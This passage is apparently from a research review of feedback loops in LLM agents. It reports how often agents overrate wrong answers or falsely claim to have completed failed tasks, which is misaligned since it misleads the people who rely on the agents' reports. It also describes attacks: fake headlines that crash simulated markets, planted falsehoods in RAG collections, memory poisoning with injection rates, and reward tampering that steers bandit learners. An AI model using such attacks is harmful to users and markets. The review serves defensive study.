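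In a real market, orders move prices, and agents read those prices before they trade again. A $5,000 account has practically no effect on prices, but many agents that use the same model and the same news can act like one very large trader. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three recent models react to news and price changes, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that reacted the same way.

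All three models sold their whole position after a single fake headline. With 400 such agents, the headline crashed the simulated market in every run. The crash didn't depend on feedback. Each agent sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle, so the agents didn't need to see each other's effect on the price.

A second simulation had no attacker but did contain a loop, in which the agents' sales lowered the price and the lower price prompted more sales. The simulation started with a crash the size of the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices briefly plunged. The price fell by 9.2% without the agents and by 17.3% when 400 agents used a model that sells when prices fall.

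As a rough illustration, suppose that every fall of one percentage point prompts enough selling to cause a further fall of $g$ points. An initial fall $F_0$ then grows to

$$F = F_0(1 + g + g^2 + \dots) = \frac{F_0}{1-g}$$

as long as $g$ is below 1. The simulated crash would correspond to a $g$ of about 0.47. The real process is less regular, partly because an agent that has sold everything can't sell again.

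An attacker could start a loop like this with a false rumour that lowers the price only slightly. The agents would then react to real prices from a real exchange. Labels that record where each piece of data came from, like those in Louck's system, wouldn't help, because they would correctly mark the price as coming from the exchange. The agents' mistake would be to treat the fall as independent evidence that something is wrong with the company.

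Wang and Saxena found two measures that removed both effects in their simulations: an automatic halt that doesn't wait for the model to respond, and strict loss limits outside the model's control. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks didn't start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. They also reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, and none described a halt that bypasses the model. Seven had published code, and none of it enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. But none of that code could place orders, so we can't infer from the missing limits how well live trading products protect themselves.

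### Generated text in a search collection

Published documents can carry feedback for much longer than prices can, because old documents stay available. Many systems search a collection of documents before answering a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Published answers can then enter the collection and turn up in later searches.

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated this process with 800 factual questions from four standard sets. The collection started with only human-written text. Five language models each wrote a short document answering every question, and the researchers added these documents to the collection. In each later round, the models read the top five search results for each question and wrote new documents, which the researchers also added. After ten rounds, the collection had gained about 50 generated documents per question.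 The models stayed the same throughout the main experiment.

Search software ranked the generated text highly from the start. Once the first five generated documents per question were added, they made up between 20% and 88% of the top five results, depending on the search method and question set. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. Chen and colleagues compare this to the "spiral of silence", the theory in communication research that people stop voicing opinions that seem unpopular.

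The final figure exaggerates the bias, though, because by then there were enough generated documents to fill all 50 places, each written to answer that exact question, and nobody had added new human text. The first round is better evidence that the search methods rank generated text above human text, although this may be partly justified, since the generated documents often contained the correct answer.

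The share of correct answers stayed about the same, although the share of questions with a correct document in the top five results fell by roughly a fifth between the first and last rounds in two of the question sets. Early on, even questions that the models got wrong often had a correct document among their top results, which could have corrected the answer. By the tenth round, the loop had pushed such documents out of the top results for almost all the questions that the models got wrong, while the questions that they got right almost always had one. The answers had also mostly settled, with fewer than 1% of questions changing between right and wrong from one round to the next.

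In another test on two question sets, the researchers replaced the models with stronger ones as the rounds went on. The share of correct answers rose from 29.5% to 33.7% in the first set and from 35.5% to 44.2% in the second. But the share of human text in the top five results still fell, from 77.7% to 5.8% in the first set and from 87.0% to 19.2% in the second.

### Planted falsehoods in the collection

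Chen and colleagues then repeated the simulation with an attacker. For each question, they chose a plausible wrong answer and had the five models write documents supporting it. These documents replaced the honest ones from the first round. The models didn't always comply, and only 48% to 64% of the documents, depending on the question set, supported the wrong answer.

The planted documents greatly increased the share of wrong answers, and in two of the four question sets the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one. The effect lasted through all the rounds, and generated text again pushed human-written text out of the search results. BM25, a search method that matches words instead of meanings, was affected least.

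However, the models did not become more likely to repeat the falsehood after that, even though the loop added many new documents based on the poison. Over the rounds, the number of correct answers rose slightly and the number of wrong ones fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models' own knowledge, or correct human text retrieved early on, allowed the system to correct itself a little.

It's also unclear whether the loop made the falsehood persist, because the original planted documents stayed in the collection throughout and might have had the same lasting effect on their own. Finding out would require applying the blocked-path test and keeping the models' new answers out of the collection.

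The researchers also tested two filters in simulations without planted falsehoods. Both slowed the decline of human text in the search results but did not stop it. The first used a detector to remove generated text. It kept the human share of the top five results above 30% in one question set. However, it reduced the share of correct answers, in one case by more than 14%, perhaps because the detector also removed useful human text. The second filter replaced results that were too similar to each other. It maintained or improved the answers but preserved little human text.

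### Convergence on a single answer

The models in *Spiral of Silence* date from 2023 and early 2024. The closest recent counterpart, *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026), used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It asked questions without a single correct answer, such as which video games are the best of all time, and measured how much the answers varied, so it isn't an exact replication.

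In each round, a model answered the same question ten times using a set of references, initially real web pages. The researchers then had the model expand one or more of its answers into articles that could serve as references in the next round. For questions that compare things, such as games or restaurants, they counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named the same ones. For other questions, the answers counted as collapsed when every sampled pair said essentially the same thing. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse.

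The researchers tried three ways of feeding the articles back. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 comparison questions.

| How the model's articles return | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Articles replace all references every round | 3% | 88% |
| One article replaces one reference every round | 3% | 88% |
| Articles join a pool and compete in a search | 2% | 77% |

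The last version is the most realistic because the original pages stay in the pool and the model's articles have to compete with them for a place in the search results. But even this version added no new outside pages during the simulation, whereas people on the real web would keep publishing.

When an article written by the model replaced just one of the original references, the answers to 23% of the comparison questions collapsed, compared with 29% when such articles replaced all of them. The models also cited their own articles more often than those articles' share of the references would predict, even when the researchers controlled for quality. This preference makes a loop stronger than the number of copies alone would make it.

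Druck and Smith also ran a control without any self-written articles, and the answers didn't collapse, so the model's own output caused the convergence. This control is close to the blocked-path test and gives better evidence of a loop than any of the experiments on trading accounts.

The answer that survives this convergence may be perfectly reasonable, and which one survives is partly a matter of chance. When the researchers ran one question nine times, different names survived each time. In another simulation, the game *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at the start and in none at the end. An attacker might exploit this sensitivity to chance by getting a product into a few early answers and letting the loop reinforce it. Druck and Smith didn't test this, and the small self-correction in *Spiral of Silence* suggests that it would be harder with a plain factual error than with a matter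 of taste.

Models already read a lot of generated text on the real web. Using a commercial detector, Druck and Smith estimated that 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in January 2026 were wholly or partly AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. These estimates depend on the detector's accuracy and don't measure how many of the pages came from ChatGPT's own earlier answers, which a feedback loop would require.

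## When a loop settles on a wrong belief

Errors in a feedback loop can grow, level off or die out. In Druck and Smith's simulations, the answers usually converged, while the planted falsehoods in *Spiral of Silence* became slightly less common over the rounds. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical model of how such a loop develops and estimates the model's parameters from a working agent. The study had no attacker, so all the wrong records came from the agent's own mistakes.

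The agent answers questions about databases by writing SQL queries. The researchers gave it 1,534 questions from BIRD, a benchmark for this task. For each question, the agent retrieves the four most similar episodes from its memory, makes a plan, writes a query and grades its own result. It then stores the episode with the grade. The agent never sees the correct answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

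### Inflated grades

Each memory $i$ has a grade $r_i$ from the agent and a true value $U_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The difference $b_i = r_i - U_i$ is the grade's inflation. Asadolahi and colleagues say that a memory has an Echo Gap if it meets two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}[b_i \mid U_i = 0] > 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(b_i, n_i \mid U_i = 0) > 0$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times the memory influences a later decision. The left-hand condition means that the agent overrates its wrong answers on average. The right-hand condition means that the wrong answers it overrates most tend to influence later decisions most.

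The researchers measure how severe the problem is by leniency, the probability that the agent accepts a wrong answer as correct. On factual questions, leniency was 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers did not establish the correct answers in the same way for all three. The SQL agent accepted 76% of its wrong answers.

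*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports similar rates for how often agents that fail a task claim to have completed it. In simulated customer service, agents claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks. The rate was only 3% on telecom tasks, the only set in which the simulated customer could check the result, though other differences between the sets may also have contributed. In a separate benchmark of coding agents that use personal apps, the rate was 76%. Advani studied reports of success, not grades in memory, but an agent that saves such reports would store failures as successes.

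### Amplification through retrieval and trust

A memory's influence depends on how often the agent retrieves it and how much the agent then trusts it. Asadolahi and colleagues write the influence of memory $i$ as $\pi(i)\,\tau(Q_i)$, where $\pi(i)$ is the probability that the agent retrieves the memory, $Q_i$ is its stored grade, and $\tau$ gives the agent's weight for a memory with that grade. An inflated grade can increase either factor.

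Suppose that the software favours memories with high grades, choosing each with probability proportional to $e^{Q_i/T}$. The constant $T$ sets how strong the preference is, and a smaller $T$ makes it stronger. If the store has $W$ wrong memories and $R$ right ones, raising the grades of the wrong ones from 0 to $b$ multiplies their share of retrievals by

$$A_{\text{ret}} = \frac{e^{b/T}\,(W + R e^{1/T})}{W e^{b/T} + R e^{1/T}} \le e^{b/T}$$

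For example, with 10 wrong memories, 90 right ones, $T = 0.5$ and honest grades, the wrong memories account for about 1.5% of retrievals. If the agent gives them all the top grade, they account for 10%, which is 6.75 times as much.

The SQL agent retrieves memories by similarity alone, so $A_{\text{ret}} = 1$. But it also sees the grades, and may rely more on a memory marked as correct. This multiplies the influence of wrong memories by

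$$A_{\text{tr}} = \frac{\tau(b)}{\tau(0)}$$

If an agent gives three times as much weight to a memory marked correct as to one marked wrong, $A_{\text{tr}}$ is 3. When grades affect both retrieval and trust, the total amplification is the retrieval amplification multiplied by $A_{\text{tr}}$.

Both formulas compare an inflated store with an uninflated one at a single moment. In the example, the ten wrong memories get 10% of retrievals, which is no more than their share of the store. Finding out whether errors build up requires tracking the store from one round to the next.

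### How the wrong share changes

Let $p$ be the share of trusted memories that are wrong, where a trusted memory is one that the agent has graded correct. The agent's error rate on new tasks rises with $p$:

$$e(p) = \min(1,\ e_0 + \kappa p)$$

Here $e_0$ is the error rate when no trusted memories are wrong. The coupling $\kappa$ is how much the error rate would rise if all of them were wrong, as long as the rate stays below 100%.

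The agent then grades its new answers. It accepts wrong answers with probability $\ell$, the leniency, and right answers with probability $s$. The wrong share of the newly accepted answers is therefore

$$q(p) = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1 - e)\,s}$$

For the SQL agent, Asadolahi and colleagues estimate $e_0 = 0.32$, $\kappa = 0.38$, $\ell = 0.76$ and $s = 0.90$. With no wrong memories, the agent gets 32 of 100 tasks wrong. It accepts about 24 of the 32 wrong answers and 61 of the 68 right ones, so 28% of its new trusted memories are wrong. The wrong memories raise its error rate to 43% in the next round, and 39% of the answers it accepts in that round are wrong.

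A fixed point is a value of $p$ that reproduces itself, so that $q(p) = p$. Substituting the formulas gives a quadratic equation:

$$\kappa(\ell - s)p^2 + \big(e_0(\ell - s) + s - \kappa\ell\big)p - e_0\ell = 0$$

With the estimated values, the only solution between 0 and 1 is $p \approx 0.45$. At that point, the agent gets about 49% of its tasks wrong, and the share of wrong answers among those it accepts is again 45%.

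A fixed point is stable if small disturbances shrink. To test this, one measures how much a small change in $p$ alters the next round's share:

$$q'(p) = \frac{\kappa\,\ell\,s}{\big(e(\ell - s) + s\big)^2} < 1$$

At the SQL agent's fixed point, $q'$ is about 0.38. If something pushes the wrong share 10 percentage points above 45%, the excess will shrink to about 4 points in the next round and 1.4 points in the round after.

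### How much feedback the SQL agent shows

Wrong memories made up 42% of the agent's trusted memories, close to the predicted 45%. The formula gives 28% without feedback, so Asadolahi and colleagues conclude that the loop makes the memory about 1.6 times as corrupt.

This test is less demanding than it seems. The agent got about 46% of the questions wrong overall. Putting that error rate and the measured $\ell$ and $s$ into the formula for $q$ directly gives 42%, because the store keeps every answer and $q$ is the share of wrong answers among those the agent accepts. The theory still has to explain why the error rate was 46% and not 32%.

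The researchers estimated $\kappa$ by comparing questions for which the agent had retrieved different proportions of trusted but wrong memories. The error rate was 32% when none of the retrieved memories were of this kind and 61% when all of them were. A straight line fitted to the data has a slope of 0.38. The slope was similar for simple, moderate and challenging questions (0.32, 0.40 and 0.34), so the benchmark's difficulty ratings don't explain the trend.

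Some smaller clusters of questions may still be hard for the agent. In such a cluster, it would get both the earlier and the later questions wrong, even if it ignored its memory. A further analysis by Asadolahi and colleagues gives some support to this explanation. Without running the agent again, they recalculated the slope as if the agent had retrieved the eight most similar memories instead of four, and the slope rose to 0.44. The agent never read the extra four memories, so they can't have caused its errors.

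Without memory, the agent was wrong 47.6% of the time. If it had graded its answers with the same leniency, about 43% of those it accepted would have been wrong, almost exactly the share observed with memory. The 28% figure therefore describes an agent that retrieves only clean memories, rather than one whose feedback path is blocked. Correct memories can help the agent as much as wrong ones hurt it, leaving the overall error rate about the same.

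The calculation also has a small mismatch. The researchers measured $\kappa$ against the share of all retrieved memories, including those the agent had graded as failures, that were both trusted and wrong, but applied it to the share of trusted memories that were wrong. Using the same measure throughout lowers the prediction from 45% to about 41%, slightly closer to the observed 42%.

Experiments that deliberately change the records give better evidence that bad records cause errors. When Asadolahi and colleagues lowered the grades of suspicious memories with their repair method, LUCID, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered less accurately as the share of misleading passages in their input rose, and that even a small share lowered accuracy. Bad records therefore probably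 do cause errors, though the size of the effect for the SQL agent is uncertain.

### Why a single dose fades

The table below uses Asadolahi and colleagues' formulas to calculate what would happen if an attacker filled the memory with wrong records, a calculation they didn't do themselves. It compares the results when the SQL agent starts with no wrong memories and when it starts with only wrong ones. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that each round's new memories replace all the old ones.

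| Round | Wrong share, clean start | Wrong share, fully poisoned start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Both stores end up with the same share of wrong entries, so the single dose has no lasting effect on the total number of errors. Even with a fully poisoned memory, the agent gets 30% of its tasks right and accepts most of those answers, which dilutes the poisoned entries. The true recovery might be faster, since the observed error rate with only bad memories was 61%, not the 70% that the straight line predicts. At a 61% error rate, the wrong share would fall to 0.57 after one round.

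However, the actual agent never deletes a memory, so poisoned records would stay in the store and recovery would take much longer. Under the same formulas, the excess over 45% would halve only after the number of trusted memories had roughly tripled. If an attacker had planted 1,000 records, the agent would have to accept about 2,000 new answers to reach that point.

The share of wrong answers in the store returns to a level that depends mainly on how often the agent accepts its own wrong answers. If the SQL agent accepted 46% of them, about the rate of false claims in Advani's airline and retail tasks, the share would settle at 27%. If it accepted 3%, the rate in his telecom tasks, the share would settle below 2%.

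Deletion changes the balance too. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) analyses a phone-operating agent that removes memories after they repeatedly fail a check. If $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the chance that a new record is bad, the ratio of bad to good memories settles at

$$\frac{b}{g} = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}}{1 - p_{\text{fail}}} \cdot \frac{P_{\text{FN}}}{P_{\text{TP}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{FN}}$ is the chance that the check flags a good memory as bad, and $P_{\text{TP}}$ is the chance that it flags a bad one. If 30% of new records are bad and the check flags 10% of good memories and 80% of bad ones, about 5% of the store will be bad. But the formula treats $p_{\text{fail}}$ as constant, so in the formula bad memories never make the agent more likely to produce new ones. It also relies on a high $P_{\text{TP}}$, although the check's instructions are to assume success unless the final screenshot clearly contradicts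 the agent's account.

### A tipping point

With other values, the loop can have two possible outcomes. A second calculation that is not in the paper uses an invented agent with $e_0 = 0.2$, $\kappa = 0.9$, $\ell = 0.2$ and $s = 0.95$. Compared with the SQL agent, it makes fewer mistakes when its memory is clean and grades much more strictly, but it depends far more on its memory.

This agent's memory has stable fixed points at $p \approx 0.07$ and $p = 1$, and an unstable one between them at about 0.85. Even a slight disturbance at the unstable point moves the store towards one of the stable ones. The next table shows what happens on either side of this tipping point.

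| Round | Starting just below | Starting just above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Once the wrong share passes about 0.89, the formula gives an error rate of 100% for the agent. The agent's strict grading then no longer helps, because although it rejects four out of five wrong answers, there are no right answers left to accept.

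A store can get stuck in a completely wrong state only if $e_0 + \kappa \ge 1$. If the sum is smaller, an agent whose store is completely wrong still gets some answers right. It accepts some of those, so the wrong share falls below 1.

There is also no second, lower stable point. When $e_0 + \kappa < 1$, $q(p)$ is above $p$ at $p = 0$ and below it at $p = 1$, so the curve of $q$ crosses the line $q = p$ an odd number of times. A quadratic equation has at most two solutions, so there is exactly one crossing, and every starting point leads to the same outcome.

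For the SQL agent, $e_0 + \kappa$ is 0.70, and only 0.75 in the analysis with eight memories, so these measurements show no sign of a tipping point.

Asadolahi and colleagues say that above a critical coupling, the better outcome loses stability and the memory becomes wholly wrong. Under their formulas, this can happen gradually or suddenly. If the SQL agent's coupling rose from 0.38 to 0.5, the wrong share would settle at 0.56. At 0.6 it would settle at 0.72, and at 0.68 it would reach 1 without passing a tipping point. With the invented agent's stricter grading, the wrong share would stay low as the coupling increased, but the tipping point would fall, reaching 0.54 at a coupling of 1.2, so less poison would be needed to pass it. A low error rate in normal use therefore doesn't rule out a sudden collapse.

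### One false belief on a narrow topic

These formulas measure the share of memories that are wrong, but not what they are wrong about. Two faulty SQL queries may have nothing in common, so a store that is 45% wrong can contain hundreds of unrelated mistakes. An attacker usually wants the agent to hold one particular false belief. That belief could disappear while the share of wrong memories stayed at 45%, or it could dominate every decision about one supplier without noticeably changing that share.

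For a single claim, errors may also not rise in proportion to the number of bad records. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested research agents in six configurations with zero to five misleading documents. Without any, the agents never reached the false conclusion. With one, they reached it 54.7% of the time on average, and with two to five, the rate rose only to between 58.3% and 61.0%.

This pattern can make a small dose grow. As a further illustration that comes from none of these papers, let $p$ be the share of trusted memories on a topic that support one planted claim. Assume that the agent never makes the claim unprompted, but repeats it in 55% of tasks when at least one of four randomly retrieved memories supports it. The rate at which it repeats the claim is then

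$$e(p) = 0.55\,\big(1 - (1 - p)^4\big)$$

When $p$ is small, this is roughly $2.2p$, and the next round's share is about $2.2p \times \ell/s$. With the SQL agent's grading, the share nearly doubles each round at first. Starting from 5%, it grows to 9%, 15%, 23% and 32%, then levels off at about 46%. With the invented agent's stricter grading, each round's share is less than half the previous one, so it shrinks toward zero.

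In this example, the claim spreads if one supporting memory leads, on average, to more than one other for each memory it replaces. But the figures come from different systems, and the misleading documents were designed to look like authoritative papers. An agent's own notes might be either more or less persuasive.

The purchasing agent's notes all concern two suppliers, so a planted claim about B has little competition for retrieval. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that agents retrieved a poisoned memory 94% to 98% of the time when a request was closely related to the memory's purpose, and 13% to 18% of the time when it was distantly related. In the closely related cases, the retrieved memory influenced the agents' actions at rates ranging from 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 89% for Gemini 3.1.

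A large memory therefore protects an agent less than one might expect. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested an attack on a medical-records agent that already had six correct memories about the victim. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 6% of the time when the agent retrieved three memories and 38% when it retrieved ten. The paper argues that attacks would be much harder in real hospitals, whose systems hold millions of records. But most of those records would be about other patients, so software that picked the memories closest to the request would rarely choose them over the poisoned ones.

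Harmless records help when they compete with poisoned ones to be retrieved. After Yang and colleagues filled the memory systems in MemoryDojo with ordinary conversations, A-MEM and Memora retrieved poison over 30% less often. When they did retrieve it, its effect on the agent's behaviour was about the same as before.

### Poison that keeps arriving

A single dose can fade because the agent's later answers dilute it. An attacker can counter this by adding new poison in every round. If planted records make up a share $a$ of each round's trusted memories, the wrong share becomes

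$$p_{t+1} = (1 - a)\,q(p_t) + a$$

In this extension of the published formulas, renewing 10% of an agent's trusted memories with poison would raise the settled wrong share from 45% to 53% for the SQL agent and from 7% to about 20% for the invented agent.

Steady injection can also push a store past its tipping point. A single injection would have to make up 85% of the invented agent's trusted memories, but a steady injection of about 40% per round would eventually have the same effect. The planted records raise the error rate a little in each round, and the additional errors raise it further. A payload that makes the agent renew it would act like steady injection without further work from the attacker.

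A steady supply of correct records would counteract the wrong belief, but might not be enough to correct it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studied a related problem, in which developers repeatedly train a model on its own output after an attacker has influenced which outputs they keep. Adding real data in every round only partly offset the attack. An agent's memory changes without any training, so the comparison is only an analogy.

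### Stable but bad outcomes

A loop can settle on a stable but bad outcome even without an attacker or careless grading. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. In one example, a bank expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the results, the data appear to confirm the prediction.

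They call a model performatively stable if it is the best possible model for the data that its own use produces. Writing $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ for the data that result from using it and $L$ for its loss, the condition is

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, L(z; \theta)$$

Retraining such a model gives the same model, so it is a fixed point. The best model overall accounts for how changing $\theta$ also changes the data. The two models generally differ, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that being a fixed point doesn't imply being the best model, or vice versa.

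*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining leads to the worst possible model. For example, the loss could be $-\theta z + \theta^2/2$, with data that always take the value $z = 0.75\,\theta$. Each retraining treats the latest data as fixed and multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so $\theta$ approaches zero. Once the effect of $\theta$ on the data is included, the loss is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at zero. Each retraining therefore increases the actual loss, even though it improves the fit to the previous round's data.

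The purchasing agent is in a similar position. Its records about A are accurate, so it is sensible to order from A, and more accurate grading would not lead it to try B. The SQL agent's problem is different because many of its records are wrong, which a better check on its answers could reveal.

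## Why correcting evidence fails to arrive or to count

The purchasing agent never orders from B, so it never produces the evidence that would correct its false belief. Other agents receive contrary evidence but don't change their behavior.

### Avoiding the test

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calls an online service, API X, that repeatedly times out. The service may have failed permanently, or it may only be limiting requests for a while. Most memory systems store a single conclusion, so the agent saves "API X failed" and stops calling the service. Some systems also derive a rule to avoid it. If the service was only limiting requests, the agent never makes the later call that would succeed. Liao and colleagues call this self-reinforcing error. It can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could start it by causing a few timeouts or planting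 a false outage notice.

The economics paper *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes a similar trap in games where each player makes the best choice given their beliefs about the others. In a self-confirming equilibrium, those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but can be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes, so players can keep repeating the game without seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs. The purchasing agent's accurate view of A and false view of B fit this description.

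Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) note that this concept places no prior restrictions on what players believe, so it leaves out what players could predict from each other's interests. An LLM might reason that a supplier that always delivered late would lose its customers, and so doubt the claim about B without having seen a delivery.

The same trap can arise from learning by trial and error. In *Adaptation as information restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) argue that people and organisations may appear to dislike risk simply because they repeat whatever has worked. They call this the hot stove effect. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner discovers it has overrated an option by continuing to choose it, but avoids options it underrates and so doesn't discover those mistakes.

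For example, suppose B delivers 90% of orders on time and many agents each try it once. The 10% that get a late delivery conclude that B is always late and never order from it again. The others keep ordering until they have an accurate estimate. The average estimate is then 81% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 0%), although no agent has seen a false record. Denrell extends the argument to learners that choose a poorly rated option less often instead of dropping it.

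### Why steering a learner can be cheap

An attacker can exploit this kind of avoidance. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a noisy reward for that option only. A good algorithm soon favours the option with the best record and tries the others less and less often. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed how to make such an algorithm choose an inferior option almost every time by lowering the rewards it receives from all the others.

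Let $\mu_i$ be the average reward of option $i$, and let option $K$ be the attacker's target. An attacker who knew the averages could subtract

$$\Delta_i = \max(\mu_i - \mu_K + \epsilon,\ 0)$$

from the reward whenever the algorithm chose another option $i$. With a small margin $\epsilon$, the target would then look best. If the algorithm normally makes only on the order of $\log T$ poor choices, the expected total of these subtractions is at most on the order of

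$$\sum_{i \ne K} \Delta_i \log T$$

The attacker has to falsify few rewards because it acts only when the algorithm tries an option other than the target, and each falsified reward makes the algorithm less likely to try that option again. Suppose the algorithm chooses at random with probability $1/t$ in round $t$. It then makes about 10 random choices in 10,000 rounds and about 14 in a million. With two options, about half of these choices land on the target, so the attacker has to falsify only a handful of rewards. In a simulation with two options, Jun and colleagues' attack led the algorithm to choose the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds. If the attacker raised the target's rewards instead, it would have to falsify a reward in almost every round.

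In practice the attacker doesn't know the true average rewards, so the published attack estimates them from past rewards and subtracts enough to keep every other option's observed average safely below the target's. The total it subtracts is still on the order of $\log T$ against two common algorithms: epsilon-greedy, which makes occasional random choices, and UCB, which gives a bonus to options it has tried less. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the total against UCB to the order of $\sqrt{\log T}$.

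Jun and colleagues' result depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker sees every choice and its true reward, and can change the reward before the algorithm reads it.
- Each option's average reward stays constant, and the attacker knows how noisy the rewards are.
- The algorithm tries other options less and less often.

If a program instead made random choices in a constant 5% of rounds, the amount of tampering the attacker needs would grow in proportion to $T$. Someone who can only publish a web page lacks the access this attack requires, but someone who controls an online service could make the service fail whenever the agent retries. An agent that never retries is even easier to steer, since one false record may be enough.

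*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) reviews later attacks on bandits, which also change the information the algorithm receives before it chooses an action. These attacks are closer to poisoning an agent's memory.

### Avoidance and repetition in LLM agents

LLM agents follow no fixed rule for trying other options, so the bandit results don't carry over directly. But recent experiments find the avoidance that such attacks exploit. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use many connected tools, reports that models often treat a temporary glitch as a permanent obstacle instead of retrying. *OdysseyArena* (2026), which tests whether agents can work out the rules of an environment over a long interaction, examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them, the agent settled early on a poor strategy without systematically testing alternatives. Because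 the sample included only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents do this in general.

Models differ in how firmly they commit to a strategy. In the card-choice experiments of *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), GPT tended to turn early outcomes into rules and follow them, while Llama kept adjusting to recent results. Agents that explored less at the start committed to a strategy sooner, but changes in early exploration did not reliably lead to worse decisions later.

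Some agents test known failures too often. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that ran machine-learning experiments. Its instructions included a warning that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting and should not be tested again. The agent tested it at least six more times, and every attempt failed. It tended to justify such repeats by claiming that the context had changed. The repeats were wasteful because the warning was true, but they would have exposed a false warning planted by an attacker.

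### Evidence that arrives but has no effect

An agent can also receive evidence without learning from it. In 13 of the failed runs in *OdysseyArena*, the agent kept trying invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. Some of these runs also showed poor exploration.

Seeing a failure can make an agent more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models before and after they saw a tool call fail. All six became more likely to write the same call again. The models' preferred output matched the failed call word for word in 19% of the test items, up from 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the input, regardless of the feedback's content. In a code-repair task, error messages pushed the models slightly away from the faulty program, but the tendency to copy it was much stronger.

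*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a record of failed searches. A record of two searches was enough to make Qwen much less likely to change its strategy. The effect was smaller or absent in the other models. A comparison with neutral documents suggests that input length doesn't fully explain the drop. Describing the searches as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference.

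An error can also survive because an agent copies it into each new version of its memory. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rewrite a short text memory at every step, based on the old memory, the last action and the latest observation. An error in the old memory can therefore persist unless the latest observation outweighs it.

In one recorded run, the agent's memory placed it in the bathroom and listed a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The next memory corrected the location but kept the error about the pot. That error remained through repeated observations of an empty pot, then became vague and disappeared without being corrected. The location became wrong again while the agent was still in the kitchen.

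The claim persisted despite contrary evidence, but there is no sign that the agent's actions strengthened it. Choi and colleagues chose the run after the fact, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

They also tried to improve the memory by training with an objective that made the model less sensitive to changes in the old memory, which should weaken inherited errors. This raised the agent's average score on unfamiliar science tasks from 45.2 to 48.6, but the researchers did not measure whether false claims disappeared sooner. A model could also become less sensitive by relying less on its history, including the correct parts.

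### How training can discourage the use of evidence

A model may learn to neglect evidence during training. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The agents had to ask useful questions and revise their beliefs in response to the answers, but were rewarded only for the final result. An agent that ignores the answers earns little extra reward for good questions, and an agent that asks poor questions gets little evidence from which to learn how to revise its beliefs. The paper calls this trap information self-locking.

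Let $I$ measure how informative the agent's actions are and $C$ how well it absorbs the results. Under the researchers' assumptions, when both are low, a small training step of size $\eta$ improves them by at most approximately

$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C)$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are positive constants that depend on the task. The closer $I$ and $C$ are to zero, the more slowly either can grow.

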